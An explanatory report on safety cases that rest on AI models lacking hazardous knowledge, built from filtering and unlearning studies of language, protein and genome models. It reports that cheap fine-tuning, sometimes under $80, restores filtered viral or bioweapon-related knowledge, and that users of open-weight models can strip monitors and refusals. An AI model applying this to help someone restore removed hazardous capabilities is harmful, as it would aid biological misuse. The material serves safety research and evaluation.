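# How Long Safety Arguments Based on Missing Knowledge Stay Valid

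## What is a safety argument from missing knowledge?

An AI model learns most of what it knows from its training data. To make a model safer, some developers leave out text or biological sequences that could help someone cause serious harm, or remove the dangerous material from the finished model. They can then argue that the model is safe because it lacks knowledge that the harm would require. Developers have relied on this argument, at least in part, for language models, protein models and genome models. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its downloadable language model gpt-oss, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The developers of the protein model ESM3-open removed data on viruses, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by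 Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a genome model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The idea comes from engineering, and Britain formally introduced it for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The standard definition quoted there requires the system to be "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", so nobody can write a safety case for a machine in general. Engineers maintain the document from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

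*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to advanced AI. It defines a safety case as a rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe if deployed in a specific setting. The claim covers a limited period, called the deployment window, during which the probability of catastrophe must stay below a threshold (for example, 0.1%). A developer who wants to run the system for longer needs a new assessment.

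They sort the possible arguments into four kinds, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument says that the system is not capable of causing the harm in question, as if the robber were a baby who cannot walk yet. In a control argument, the robber is capable but in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free but firmly committed to the law. In a deference argument, a credible security manager vouches for the diamond's safety. A sound inability argument still holds after someone removes every restriction on the system. A knowledge-absence argument is an inability argument based on the system lacking particular hazardous knowledge. It can stop holding if the system gains that knowledge, just as the baby can learn to walk.

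Developers usually try to show inability through tests. In the version that Clymer and colleagues set out, a red team (people acting as attackers) first lists the ways in which users or the AI could cause the harm. Testing those directly would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that a system could do if it could do the real thing. The developers then try hard to get the system to pass, including by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, here demonstrations of the proxy tasks. If the system still fails, the developers must show that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability had it been there, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers would be. They must also show that the system will stay incapable during the deployment window, even as it learns or people modify it, which a test on release day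 cannot establish by itself.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, applied the pattern to cyberattacks. They split the claim of no unacceptable cyber risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and turned each scenario into hacking exercises with a pass mark. They also listed "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. A short guide to the same work, the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, warns that confidence in any such argument should fall as test results get close to the threshold, because doubts about the tests and the threshold begin to matter more.

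A failed test on its own does not show why the model failed. The model may be incapable, or the testers may have asked badly. If the developer never trained the model on the relevant material, there is at least a reason to expect the failure to last. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the research group EleutherAI about its experiments with filtered models, argues that even a model stripped of all its refusals is unlikely to help with a subject it knows nothing about.

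### Taking knowledge out, and putting it back

As a harmless example, suppose a developer trains a language model on a huge collection of text after removing everything about the King's Gambit, a family of chess openings in which White offers a pawn on the second move in return for a quick attack. The rest of the chess material stays in. The "harm" to prevent is the model coaching an ordinary club player to win tournament games with this opening.

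The developer here has used data filtering, which means removing selected documents, passages or sequences from the training data before training the model. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) searched for telltale terms and passed the suspicious documents to a small classifier program to filter the data for some of its models. Unlearning removes selected knowledge from a model that has already been trained. In a third approach, the developer steers the dangerous knowledge into a small part of the model during training and then cuts that part out.

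Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, point out that no unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw the material. So if a filtered model can get around its gap by reasoning or reading, an unlearned model can too. An unlearned model also once had the knowledge, and the procedure may only have hidden it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, summarise earlier experiments in which a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning restored what developers had suppressed after training, while undoing a data filter took orders of magnitude more computation. The relearning cost is the data, computation or money needed to restore removed knowledge by fine-tuning. It is higher for a filtered model, but still finite.

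Both methods act on the weights, the numerical parameters in which a model stores what it has learned. But a model can also use the text in its input. If a user pastes a chapter on the King's Gambit into the conversation, the chess model can answer questions about it without any change to its weights. Text supplied this way is called in-context information. Retrieval automates this step by using software to fetch documents from the web or a database and place them in the input. Shumailov and colleagues count all of this as the model's knowledge, including documents it could retrieve but has not yet retrieved. By that definition, the system a person uses may know the King's Gambit even if the model's weights do not contain it. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge in the weights and the use of in-context information separately. Their filtered models did poorly on a closed-book exam but well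 on an open-book exam, in which the relevant passage came with the question.

Who holds the weights also matters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because there is no reliable way to stop people using the copies they already have. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a fix for such a model reaches only those who choose to install it.

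A large part of the argument's appeal is that it can still apply after a developer releases a model's weights. A user who has the weights can switch off any monitor or content filter around the model, so control arguments mostly fail for open-weight models, and fine-tuning can remove trained refusals. Missing knowledge is one of the few protections that remain part of the model itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes curating the training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign after modification, but adds that nobody yet understands which capabilities this works for. Developers therefore rely on the argument most for models they cannot withdraw if it fails. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues ask for more foresight in a safety case for an open release.

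### The five premises

Written out in full, the knowledge-absence argument has five premises:

1. The filter (or the unlearning procedure) caught the hazardous material.
2. The weights therefore lack it.
3. The model cannot work it out from what it still has.
4. Neither the model nor its user can readily supply it from elsewhere.
5. Without it, the harmful task fails.

Premise 1 only supports premise 2, so the argument survives if a few stray documents slip through but the model learns nothing from them. Premises 2, 3 and 4 together establish that the knowledge is not available, and premise 5 links that to safety. The argument needs all of premises 2 to 5, so it fails as soon as any one of them does.

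**The filter caught the material.** This premise is about the past, but it can still turn out to be false. A filter can only catch what its makers thought to look for. The chess developer might delete every page with the words "King's Gambit" and miss a history of the nineteenth century that prints only the moves of the Immortal Game of 1851, which began with that opening. People's view of what is hazardous can also change. If analysts discover next year that an obscure position from another opening leads to the same attack, the old filter will have let relevant material through, even though the data hasn't changed. The premise also covers only one dataset, so a successor model trained on newer text needs its own filter and its own check.

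**The weights lack it.** Developers can and should test this claim directly, since a good filter is only indirect evidence for it. Brixi and colleagues checked that Evo 2 modelled the excluded viral sequences poorly. Such a result applies only to the weights as they were on the day of the test. If someone later fine-tunes the chess model on opening manuals, it becomes a new model that hasn't been tested, even if it keeps the old name. Clymer and colleagues also consider systems that keep learning while in use and might pick up missing steps from hundreds of conversations with experts.

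**The model cannot work it out.** The chess model still has the rules, general principles and thousands of games with other openings. Whether it can reconstruct the King's Gambit from these depends on how well it reasons and how long its user lets it think, and the weights alone determine neither. Better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan and check its work, can make an unchanged model more capable. So a developer who tested the model with one minute of reasoning per move has shown little about what it can do with an hour.

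**Nobody can readily supply it.** This premise depends on the tools connected to the model, the people using it and what has been published. A new book on the King's Gambit weakens the premise for every chess model on the day it comes out. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the material, a person could use the same tool without the model, which then adds little. That seems right for looking up a single fact. It is less convincing for coaching, because a club player who finds a 400-page manual still has to understand it, and a model that has read the manual can explain it move by move.

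**Without it, the task fails.** This premise is more about the world than about the model, and it is easy to take for granted. A model that calculates well during the game may not need to know any opening theory. O'Brien and colleagues caution that their main benchmark measures factual knowledge related to a risk and does not directly evaluate the ability to cause harm. A low score on such a test supports premise 2 but does not establish premise 5. Premise 5 can also stop being true when somebody invents an easier method that skips the missing step.

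A careful developer would therefore have to narrow the claim "this model cannot coach the King's Gambit" to something like "as of 1 December 2026, this version of the model, with no further training, no search tool and at most ten minutes of reasoning per answer, cannot coach a club player who has no book on the opening". The developer could attach an expiry condition to this much narrower claim. A developer that runs the model as an online service can maintain several of those conditions itself, but one that releases the weights controls none of them afterward.

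### Facts to deduce, facts to measure, and skill

How quickly the premises fail depends on what sort of knowledge is missing.

Some of the missing knowledge can be deduced from other facts. For example, someone who knows the rules of chess can work out, with enough patience, whether White's pawn sacrifice leaves the king open to a particular check. Shumailov and colleagues call the starting facts axioms and the derived ones theorems. Deleting a theorem but keeping its axioms hides the theorem only from those who cannot derive it. With this kind of gap, the safety argument depends mainly on premise 3. The gap probably closes fastest, because closing it requires only better reasoning or more computing time, not new information.

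Other facts must be measured. To find out how often club players win with the King's Gambit, or which reply their opponents choose most, somebody has to collect the games and count, because the answer can't be worked out from the rules. A model might make a fair guess from the record of similar openings, so the protection is not complete, but many fields need the exact value. Gaps of this kind should last until someone publishes the result, or until the system can retrieve it or run the experiment itself. That could take decades or happen next week, and it has little to do with how clever the model is.

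A model may also lack tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An experienced gambit player senses when an attack has faded and it is time to win the pawn back, but often cannot say how. A computer can practise chess by playing against itself millions of times. Manual work offers no such shortcut, so this gap is likely to close most slowly. A data filter does little to create the gap, because it removes text and the skill was never in the text. For the same reason, a written exam on tacit skill can test only the part that somebody has put into words. A safety case that relies on tacit knowledge is therefore a claim about the user's manual skill and experience, and a user who already has the skill may need only facts from the model.

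## How much does filtering remove, and does it hold in larger models?

Researchers measure a filter's effect by training two models in the same way, one on all the data and one on what the filter lets through, and comparing them. Training both from scratch is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones people use. These experiments test the first two premises, that the filter caught the material and that the weights therefore lack it.

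O'Brien and colleagues ran the comparison with models of 6.9 billion parameters and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more instructional and specialist material.

Their filter used a list of terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology related to bioweapons. About 92% of the web documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase and restore the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from that phase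 to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, when guessing should score 25%, so O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions. The first dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second had 1,076 questions and made the model rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than a model that had undergone circuit breaking, a treatment after training that disrupts how a model processes a chosen subject. Filtering did no visible damage to common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge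 of 53 subjects outside biology.

This is good evidence for premise 2 on the day of the test. But the unfiltered model barely reached 50% on the original questions, so there was not much knowledge to remove.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times longer than models given the best post-training treatments. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a customer might do for innocent reasons, did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

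A run of 10,000 steps costs little, though, about $50 by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, and think that good data would be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues guess that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. That seems right for the first attacker, but if somebody then shares the dataset, the next attacker pays only for the $50 run.

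Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for bad behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model can produce rude text without any specific knowledge, whereas a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents that a filter can find.

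Anthropic got a weaker result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The model's score on hazardous-knowledge questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so its lead over chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% relative reduction they reported. The model did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, code or prose.

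So two thirds of the lead over guessing remained after filtering. Some of that may be skill at multiple-choice tests, because the questions came from the same WMDP collection as the ones with the longest-answer shortcut. Even so, a developer could hardly use this score to argue that the weights lack the knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost third.

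### What slips through

Developers also can't easily tell in advance which filter will work. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on sample documents using the F1 score, which combines how much of the harmful text a classifier catches with how often the text it flags is actually harmful. A large language model following written instructions scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, and a small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. But when they filtered the training data with both, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions. They suspect the reason is that language models wrote the sample documents, which may not have looked much like real web pages. A developer who wants to establish premise 1 therefore needs more evidence than a good classifier score.

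Models can also learn from very small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, learned basic French from a collection of English documents because a few of them quoted a French sentence or two. Similar leakage is a problem for vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date.

Rathi and Radford measured how labelling mistakes affect filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they added more errors at random, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the filter to remove anything remotely suspicious. A large enough model can still learn most of the useful material from what is left, but it will be somewhat worse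 at everything.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that their biology classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

### Bigger models, wider gaps

In three studies from 2026, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. One might expect filtering to fail at larger sizes instead, because larger models learn more from each example, so stray documents should teach them more, and they are better at inferring missing knowledge from related subjects.

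Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using either a filter that removed whole documents about medicine or one that removed only medical words and phrases. They found that an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth as much computation as the largest document-filtered model to predict medical text equally well, and less than one seven-thousandth as much as the largest word-filtered model. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria", and the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

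The figure of 7,000 makes the effect of filtering seem larger than it is. The better a model already is, the more computation each further improvement takes, so a moderate difference in predicting text becomes a huge ratio of computation. But the ratio grew steadily with model size under both filters.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, went up to 5 billion parameters. They kept virology in the training data and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Their measure is similar but the other way up:

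compute ratio = training the unfiltered model needs to match the filtered model ÷ the unfiltered model's full training

A ratio of 1 means filtering had no effect, and 0 would mean it left the model with no knowledge of the subject. As model size increased, the ratio fell for the removed subjects but stayed close to 1 for the others.

Their suggested explanation is that a small model learns mostly how English works from a text on nuclear physics, and it can learn that from any other text. A large model already knows English well, so more of what it gains from the physics text is physics, which the filtered model cannot get elsewhere. This fits one of their smaller experiments, where a tiny model trained on children's stories, with all the stories about a deadline left out, still reached a ratio of 0.65 on deadline stories because it had learned everything else that makes up a story.

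These results are evidence against the view that filtering works less well in larger models. But a larger filtered model is not necessarily safer than a smaller one, even if it falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, because a safety case depends on whether the filtered model itself can do the harmful task. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

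Filtering therefore seems to delay a model's learning of a subject rather than prevent it. If developers increase their training budgets fivefold every year, a filter that makes a model 30 times less efficient at learning a subject would delay a given level of knowledge by about two years, and one that makes it 7,000 times less efficient would delay it by about five and a half. A developer could use a measured factor to estimate a date in this way, but these figures are not forecasts, because the factor changes with model size and nobody has measured it for hazardous subjects.

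The trend toward more effective filtering in larger models might also reverse beyond some size. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that got past the filter. Roland and colleagues have not tested their trend at the scale of the leading models, and they trained only one model of each kind at their two largest sizes.

### Proteins, and an eighty-dollar repair

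The third study tested filtering on biology itself. Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a protein language model that treats a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million protein sequences.

They defined six nested sets of proteins to exclude, called tiers. Tier 0, the broadest, contains all viral proteins and any others that closely resemble them (4.8% of the data). Tier 1 contains only the viral proteins (0.9%), tier 2 only those from viruses that infect eukaryotes (0.26%), and tier 3 only those from viruses that infect humans (0.11%). They used the last two tiers, pathogens of concern and influenza A, only for testing. Because the 3-billion-parameter model was so expensive to train, they tried only tiers 0 and 1 on it.

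The table gives the results for tier 0. The second column shows how much less probability, on average, the filtered model gave to the correct amino acid in a viral protein than an unfiltered model of the same size did. This column converts the difference in loss, the usual measure of prediction error, into probability. That difference rose from about 0.007 to 0.26. The last column is the cost of the computing time needed for the filtered model to match the unfiltered one, at $4 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip.

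| Parameters | Drop in probability of the correct amino acid | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | under 1% | under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 2% | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 8% | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 15% | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 23% | $47 to $79 |

Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins at any size. The same pattern appeared when the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, models with the tier 1 filter improved 99% as much as unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. Removing more data strengthened the effect, with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3 and had about 1.6 times the effect.

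So the filter had its strongest effect on the largest model, and anyone with the right data could undo it for less than $80. The two findings fit together once the cost is split into its parts:

relearning cost = tokens needed × computation per token × price of computation

Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest model needs 4.1 times as much per token as the next largest, which accounts for much of the increase in cost from $15 to between $47 and $79. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models also needed more tokens, because although they improved more with each step of fine-tuning, they had a wider gap to close.

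Even so, relearning took at most 1.3 billion tokens, compared with the 315 billion on which each model had trained. At the same prices, training the largest model from scratch would cost roughly $19,000. Restoring the viral knowledge costs only a small fraction of that, because the model has already learned how proteins work. The cost of relearning can therefore rise several-fold with each increase in model size and still be under half a percent of the cost of the original training.

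Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. If it rose only in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost between $5,000 and $8,000. That might deter a hobbyist, but probably not a group that can afford to run such a model. Their estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, though protein data is mostly public.

### Was the knowledge ever gone?

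The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open already rely on exclusions of this kind. Maiwald and colleagues report that the exclusion made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but did little harm to its performance elsewhere. They point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter.

Wei, Siegel and Henderson, of Princeton, Scale AI and other institutions, tested Evo 2 further in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. They report that 50 steps of fine-tuning, which took less than an hour on a single H100, restored the model's ability to predict an excluded type of virus. They also concluded that the model had some of the knowledge even before fine-tuning. Without changing the model, they applied a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that reads information from a model's internal activity instead of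 its answers. The probe predicted the effects of mutations in viruses about as well as ESM2-650M, a protein model whose developers had not filtered its data.

Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered models with unfiltered twins and found a large gap. Wei and colleagues looked for any useful signal in a filtered model and found some. Both results can hold because a filtered model can perform much worse than its twin and still retain some relevant knowledge.

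The filtered protein models also improved on viral proteins as they got larger, even though they were trained on none. Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as other proteins, so part of what a model learns from those carries over. Evo 2 may therefore have learned this part of its ability from other data, rather than retained it despite filtering.

Matching ESM2-650M also does not show that the filter removed nothing, since an unfiltered Evo 2 might have done far better. ESM2-650M is a different kind of model, and Maiwald and colleagues note that the ESM-2 family does relatively poorly on viral proteins. The correlation between predictions and measurements was only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse.

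The results therefore don't conflict, and they agree on how hard relearning is. But they make premise 2 harder to establish. Evo 2's developers checked that the model predicts the excluded sequences badly, but that check misses whatever a probe could find inside the model. Further training on harmless data can also restore some of the missing ability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered models further on non-viral proteins only, the models regained part of the lost ability on viral ones. Further training on Wikipedia text had no such effect on the language models that O'Brien and colleagues tested, perhaps because it has so little to do with the missing subject. So a developer who fine-tunes a filtered model on a neighbouring subject should repeat the tests, even if nobody wants the hazardous knowledge back.

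### Attempts to make relearning more expensive

One option is knowledge localisation, in which the developer steers hazardous knowledge into a part of the model that can be removed. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the version that later work builds on. In the variant by Shilov and colleagues, the developer reserves a small share of the weights before training starts. Training on text labelled hazardous can change only the reserved weights. For text known to be safe, the developer switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text without a clear label can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

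Localisation has an advantage over filtering when labels are wrong. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. If the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the filtered model soon began to learn the language. With localisation, the missed stories had much less effect. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in Spanish, they also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish stories, so deleting those weights removes that knowledge too.

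Roland and colleagues found the same with a related method that gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. When they labelled only half of the training data, plain filtering left a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, so the model was nearly as good on them as an unfiltered one. Their modules lowered the ratio to 0.60. A developer can also leave a module in place for trusted users, so one training run can produce several versions of the model.

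Localisation mainly strengthens premise 1, because it tolerates mistakes in the labels. It does little to make the removed knowledge harder to relearn. Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and the model needed 92 million tokens of text to relearn the subject, exactly the same as after strict filtering. When they instead used unlearning to suppress the knowledge after training, it came back after 13 million tokens.

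A method from November 2026 aims to make filtered knowledge harder to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. Throughout training, after every 50 normal steps, they used some of the filtered documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

The effect grew quickly with model size. At 113 million parameters, the treated model needed 3 times as much medical text as a filtered one to catch up with an unfiltered model, and at about 1 billion parameters it needed 20 times as much. Its general ability fell little, but it got noticeably worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a similar idea, training their models on false information about biological threats. This did not help, and the models often scored higher on the hazardous questions, perhaps because they had become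 more familiar with the vocabulary.

The filtered model with 1 billion parameters caught up after 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, about the length of a short novel. The treated model needed about twenty times as much, 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only perhaps fifteen novels, or 0.010% of the text it had trained on. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, the computation would cost a few cents. Glarou and Jaggi say that every method they tested failed within the budget they gave the attacker.

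The amounts of text differ enormously from one study to another:

| Study | Largest model tested | Knowledge removed | Text needed to undo filtering | Text needed to undo other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to bioweapons | Resisted up to 305 million tokens | A few hundred steps for earlier safeguards |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Up to 1.3 billion | Not tested |
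| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million | Localisation 92 million, unlearning 13 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | DETER 2.09 million, unlearning 0.15 million |

Filtering seems to last almost a thousand times longer in the Wikipedia experiment than in the medical one, although the Wikipedia model was only a quarter of the size. The subjects, texts and definitions of success all differ, and nobody has run these tests side by side. The figures are therefore useful for ranking methods within one study, but not for estimating how much retraining it takes to undo a filter in general. A developer who cites such a figure in a safety case has to say which test it comes from.

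The studies' results also differ on how model size affects the amount of text needed. The amount rose with size in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. In Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language models, it fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, as the models became nine times larger. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger language models needed less text relative to their original training. This matters because, for hazardous subjects, the text is probably the hardest part to obtain. If a larger model needs no more of it, the main obstacle does not grow, even though the computing costs more.

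### What the proxies do not measure

All of these experiments use stand-ins for the real danger, and different stand-ins can give conflicting results. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as restored once it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, but a model can get better at this partly by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. Their treated models had already met this standard before further fine-tuning, yet afterward they still did worse on medical exam questions than ordinary filtered models given the same fine-tuning. This suggests that some of the safeguard remained in models that had counted as restored.

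Averages can also hide large differences between viruses. In the largest protein model with the tier 1 filter, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about three quarters of the total loss in performance on viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues found that, at 650 million parameters, the same filter had about a fifth as much effect on the listed pathogens of concern as on other viruses that infect humans. A developer who reported only the average would make the filter look more effective against those pathogens than it was. Maiwald and colleagues add that no benchmark yet connects scores like these to actual biological risk.

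The language-model tests mostly measure factual knowledge, but a person trying to cause harm would also need to plan, solve problems and work with their hands. Except in O'Brien and colleagues' open-book exam, the models also had no outside help.

The models are also too weak to test directly whether filtering prevents harm. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. If the unfiltered twin cannot do the harmful task either, the comparison can show only that filtering reduces knowledge. The largest model here has 6.9 billion parameters, while the open-weight gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion, so applying the published evidence on filtering to models of that size requires extrapolation.

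## Why can deleted knowledge follow from what remains?

Premise 3 of the knowledge-absence argument is that the model cannot work out the missing knowledge from what it still has. But filtering and unlearning remove statements of a fact and usually leave the other facts it could be derived from, because permitted subjects also depend on those facts.

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with animals. Their toy model uses six features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer bans tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has every feature that made up a tiger, because "big" and "striped" are part of the definition of a zebra and the others define a cat. Deleting "striped" as well would prevent the model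 from reconstructing the tiger concept, but the model would lose zebras too.

The model has lost only the definition that joins the features together, and a user can supply that in one sentence. It is less clear that the model could restore the definition unaided, since nothing in the six features implies that big, striped cats exist. So the example mainly shows that a model that knows all the features needs very little outside help to recover the deleted knowledge.

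Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, extend the point to dangerous capabilities. They distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from capabilities, which arise from combining many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields. A model might therefore rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge that the developer chose to keep. Barez and colleagues argue this from how capabilities arise and did not measure how often it happens.

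Removing more knowledge to prevent such inferences also removes knowledge the developer wanted to keep. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but a model that knew no school chemistry would have lost far more than its developer intended. The paper also describes CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model could still draw something very like him because its training data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. That example is a leak in the filter (premise 1). Developers face a harder problem when nothing has leaked and the model can still derive the fact from what remains.

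### Facts, rules and closure

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) make this idea precise. They write a fact as two things and a relation between them, so (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) means that Camila's husband is Xavier. K is the set of facts the model knows, and R is a set of rules, each of which produces a new fact from existing ones. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), is everything that follows from K under R. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains K and that the rules in R can't add to.

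In their example, the developer wants to delete the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and R contains this rule:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

With Camila as X, Xavier as Z and Wyatt as Y, the rule and the remaining facts directly imply the deleted fact. Wu and colleagues call such a deletion superficial. In deep unlearning, the developer removes a set of facts U so that the target fact is not in Ω(K − U, R), the closure containing the remaining facts and everything the rules can derive from them.

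A deep unlearning set is minimal if deleting only part of it would not keep the target fact from being deduced from what remains. The two minimal sets here are the child fact with the husband fact and the child fact with the father fact. The developer has to delete either the husband fact or the father fact, though both are harmless, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

### Why a sufficient deletion can stop sufficing

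If K grows to a larger set K′ and R grows to R′, with nothing lost from either, then Ω(K′, R′) contains all of Ω(K, R). By definition, Ω(K, R) is the smallest set that contains K and that the rules in R cannot extend. Ω(K′, R′) also contains K, because it contains K′. The rules in R cannot extend it either, because they all belong to R′, whose rules add nothing to it. Ω(K, R) therefore lies inside it.

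Mathematicians call this property monotonicity. A target outside the larger closure must also be outside the smaller one, but the reverse does not hold. A deletion that was deep enough last year may therefore be too shallow today, but new knowledge cannot make up for a deletion that was already too shallow. New publications enlarge K for anyone who reads them alongside the model, and better reasoning enlarges the part of R that a model can use.

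A deleted fact can follow from what remains once the model learns one more fact. Suppose the developer has deleted both the child fact and the father fact, and the model still knows that Camila has a daughter, Nora (an addition to the original example). R also contains a rule that Wu and colleagues used in their experiment: if C is A's child and B's sister, then B is A's child. The deletion is deep, because no remaining fact mentions Wyatt. Then a school newsletter reports that Wyatt's sister is Nora. The report mentions neither Camila nor Xavier, so a filter for their names would let it through, but the deleted child fact now follows in one step.

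A model can also recover a deleted fact by learning to use a new rule. If the model knew about Wyatt's sister all along but could not apply the sister rule, deleting the fact was enough for that model. Once a better-trained version learns to apply the rule, it can infer the deleted fact, even though nobody has published anything new.

### Attempts to delete deeply

Wu and colleagues tested whether existing unlearning methods achieve deep deletion. They invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They also wrote 48 rules for deducing the family facts. They trained four language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on all 700 facts, then used four unlearning methods to delete 55 family facts, one at a time.

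Recall is the share of a minimal deep unlearning set that a method removed, using the set it came closest to removing. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept. No method reached 0.8 on both. Among results with a recall of at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, so even then deleting one fact also removed about 23% of the facts outside the set. One method managed superficial deletion without significant loss. Deep deletion is much harder because deleting a single target can require removing more than ten other facts.

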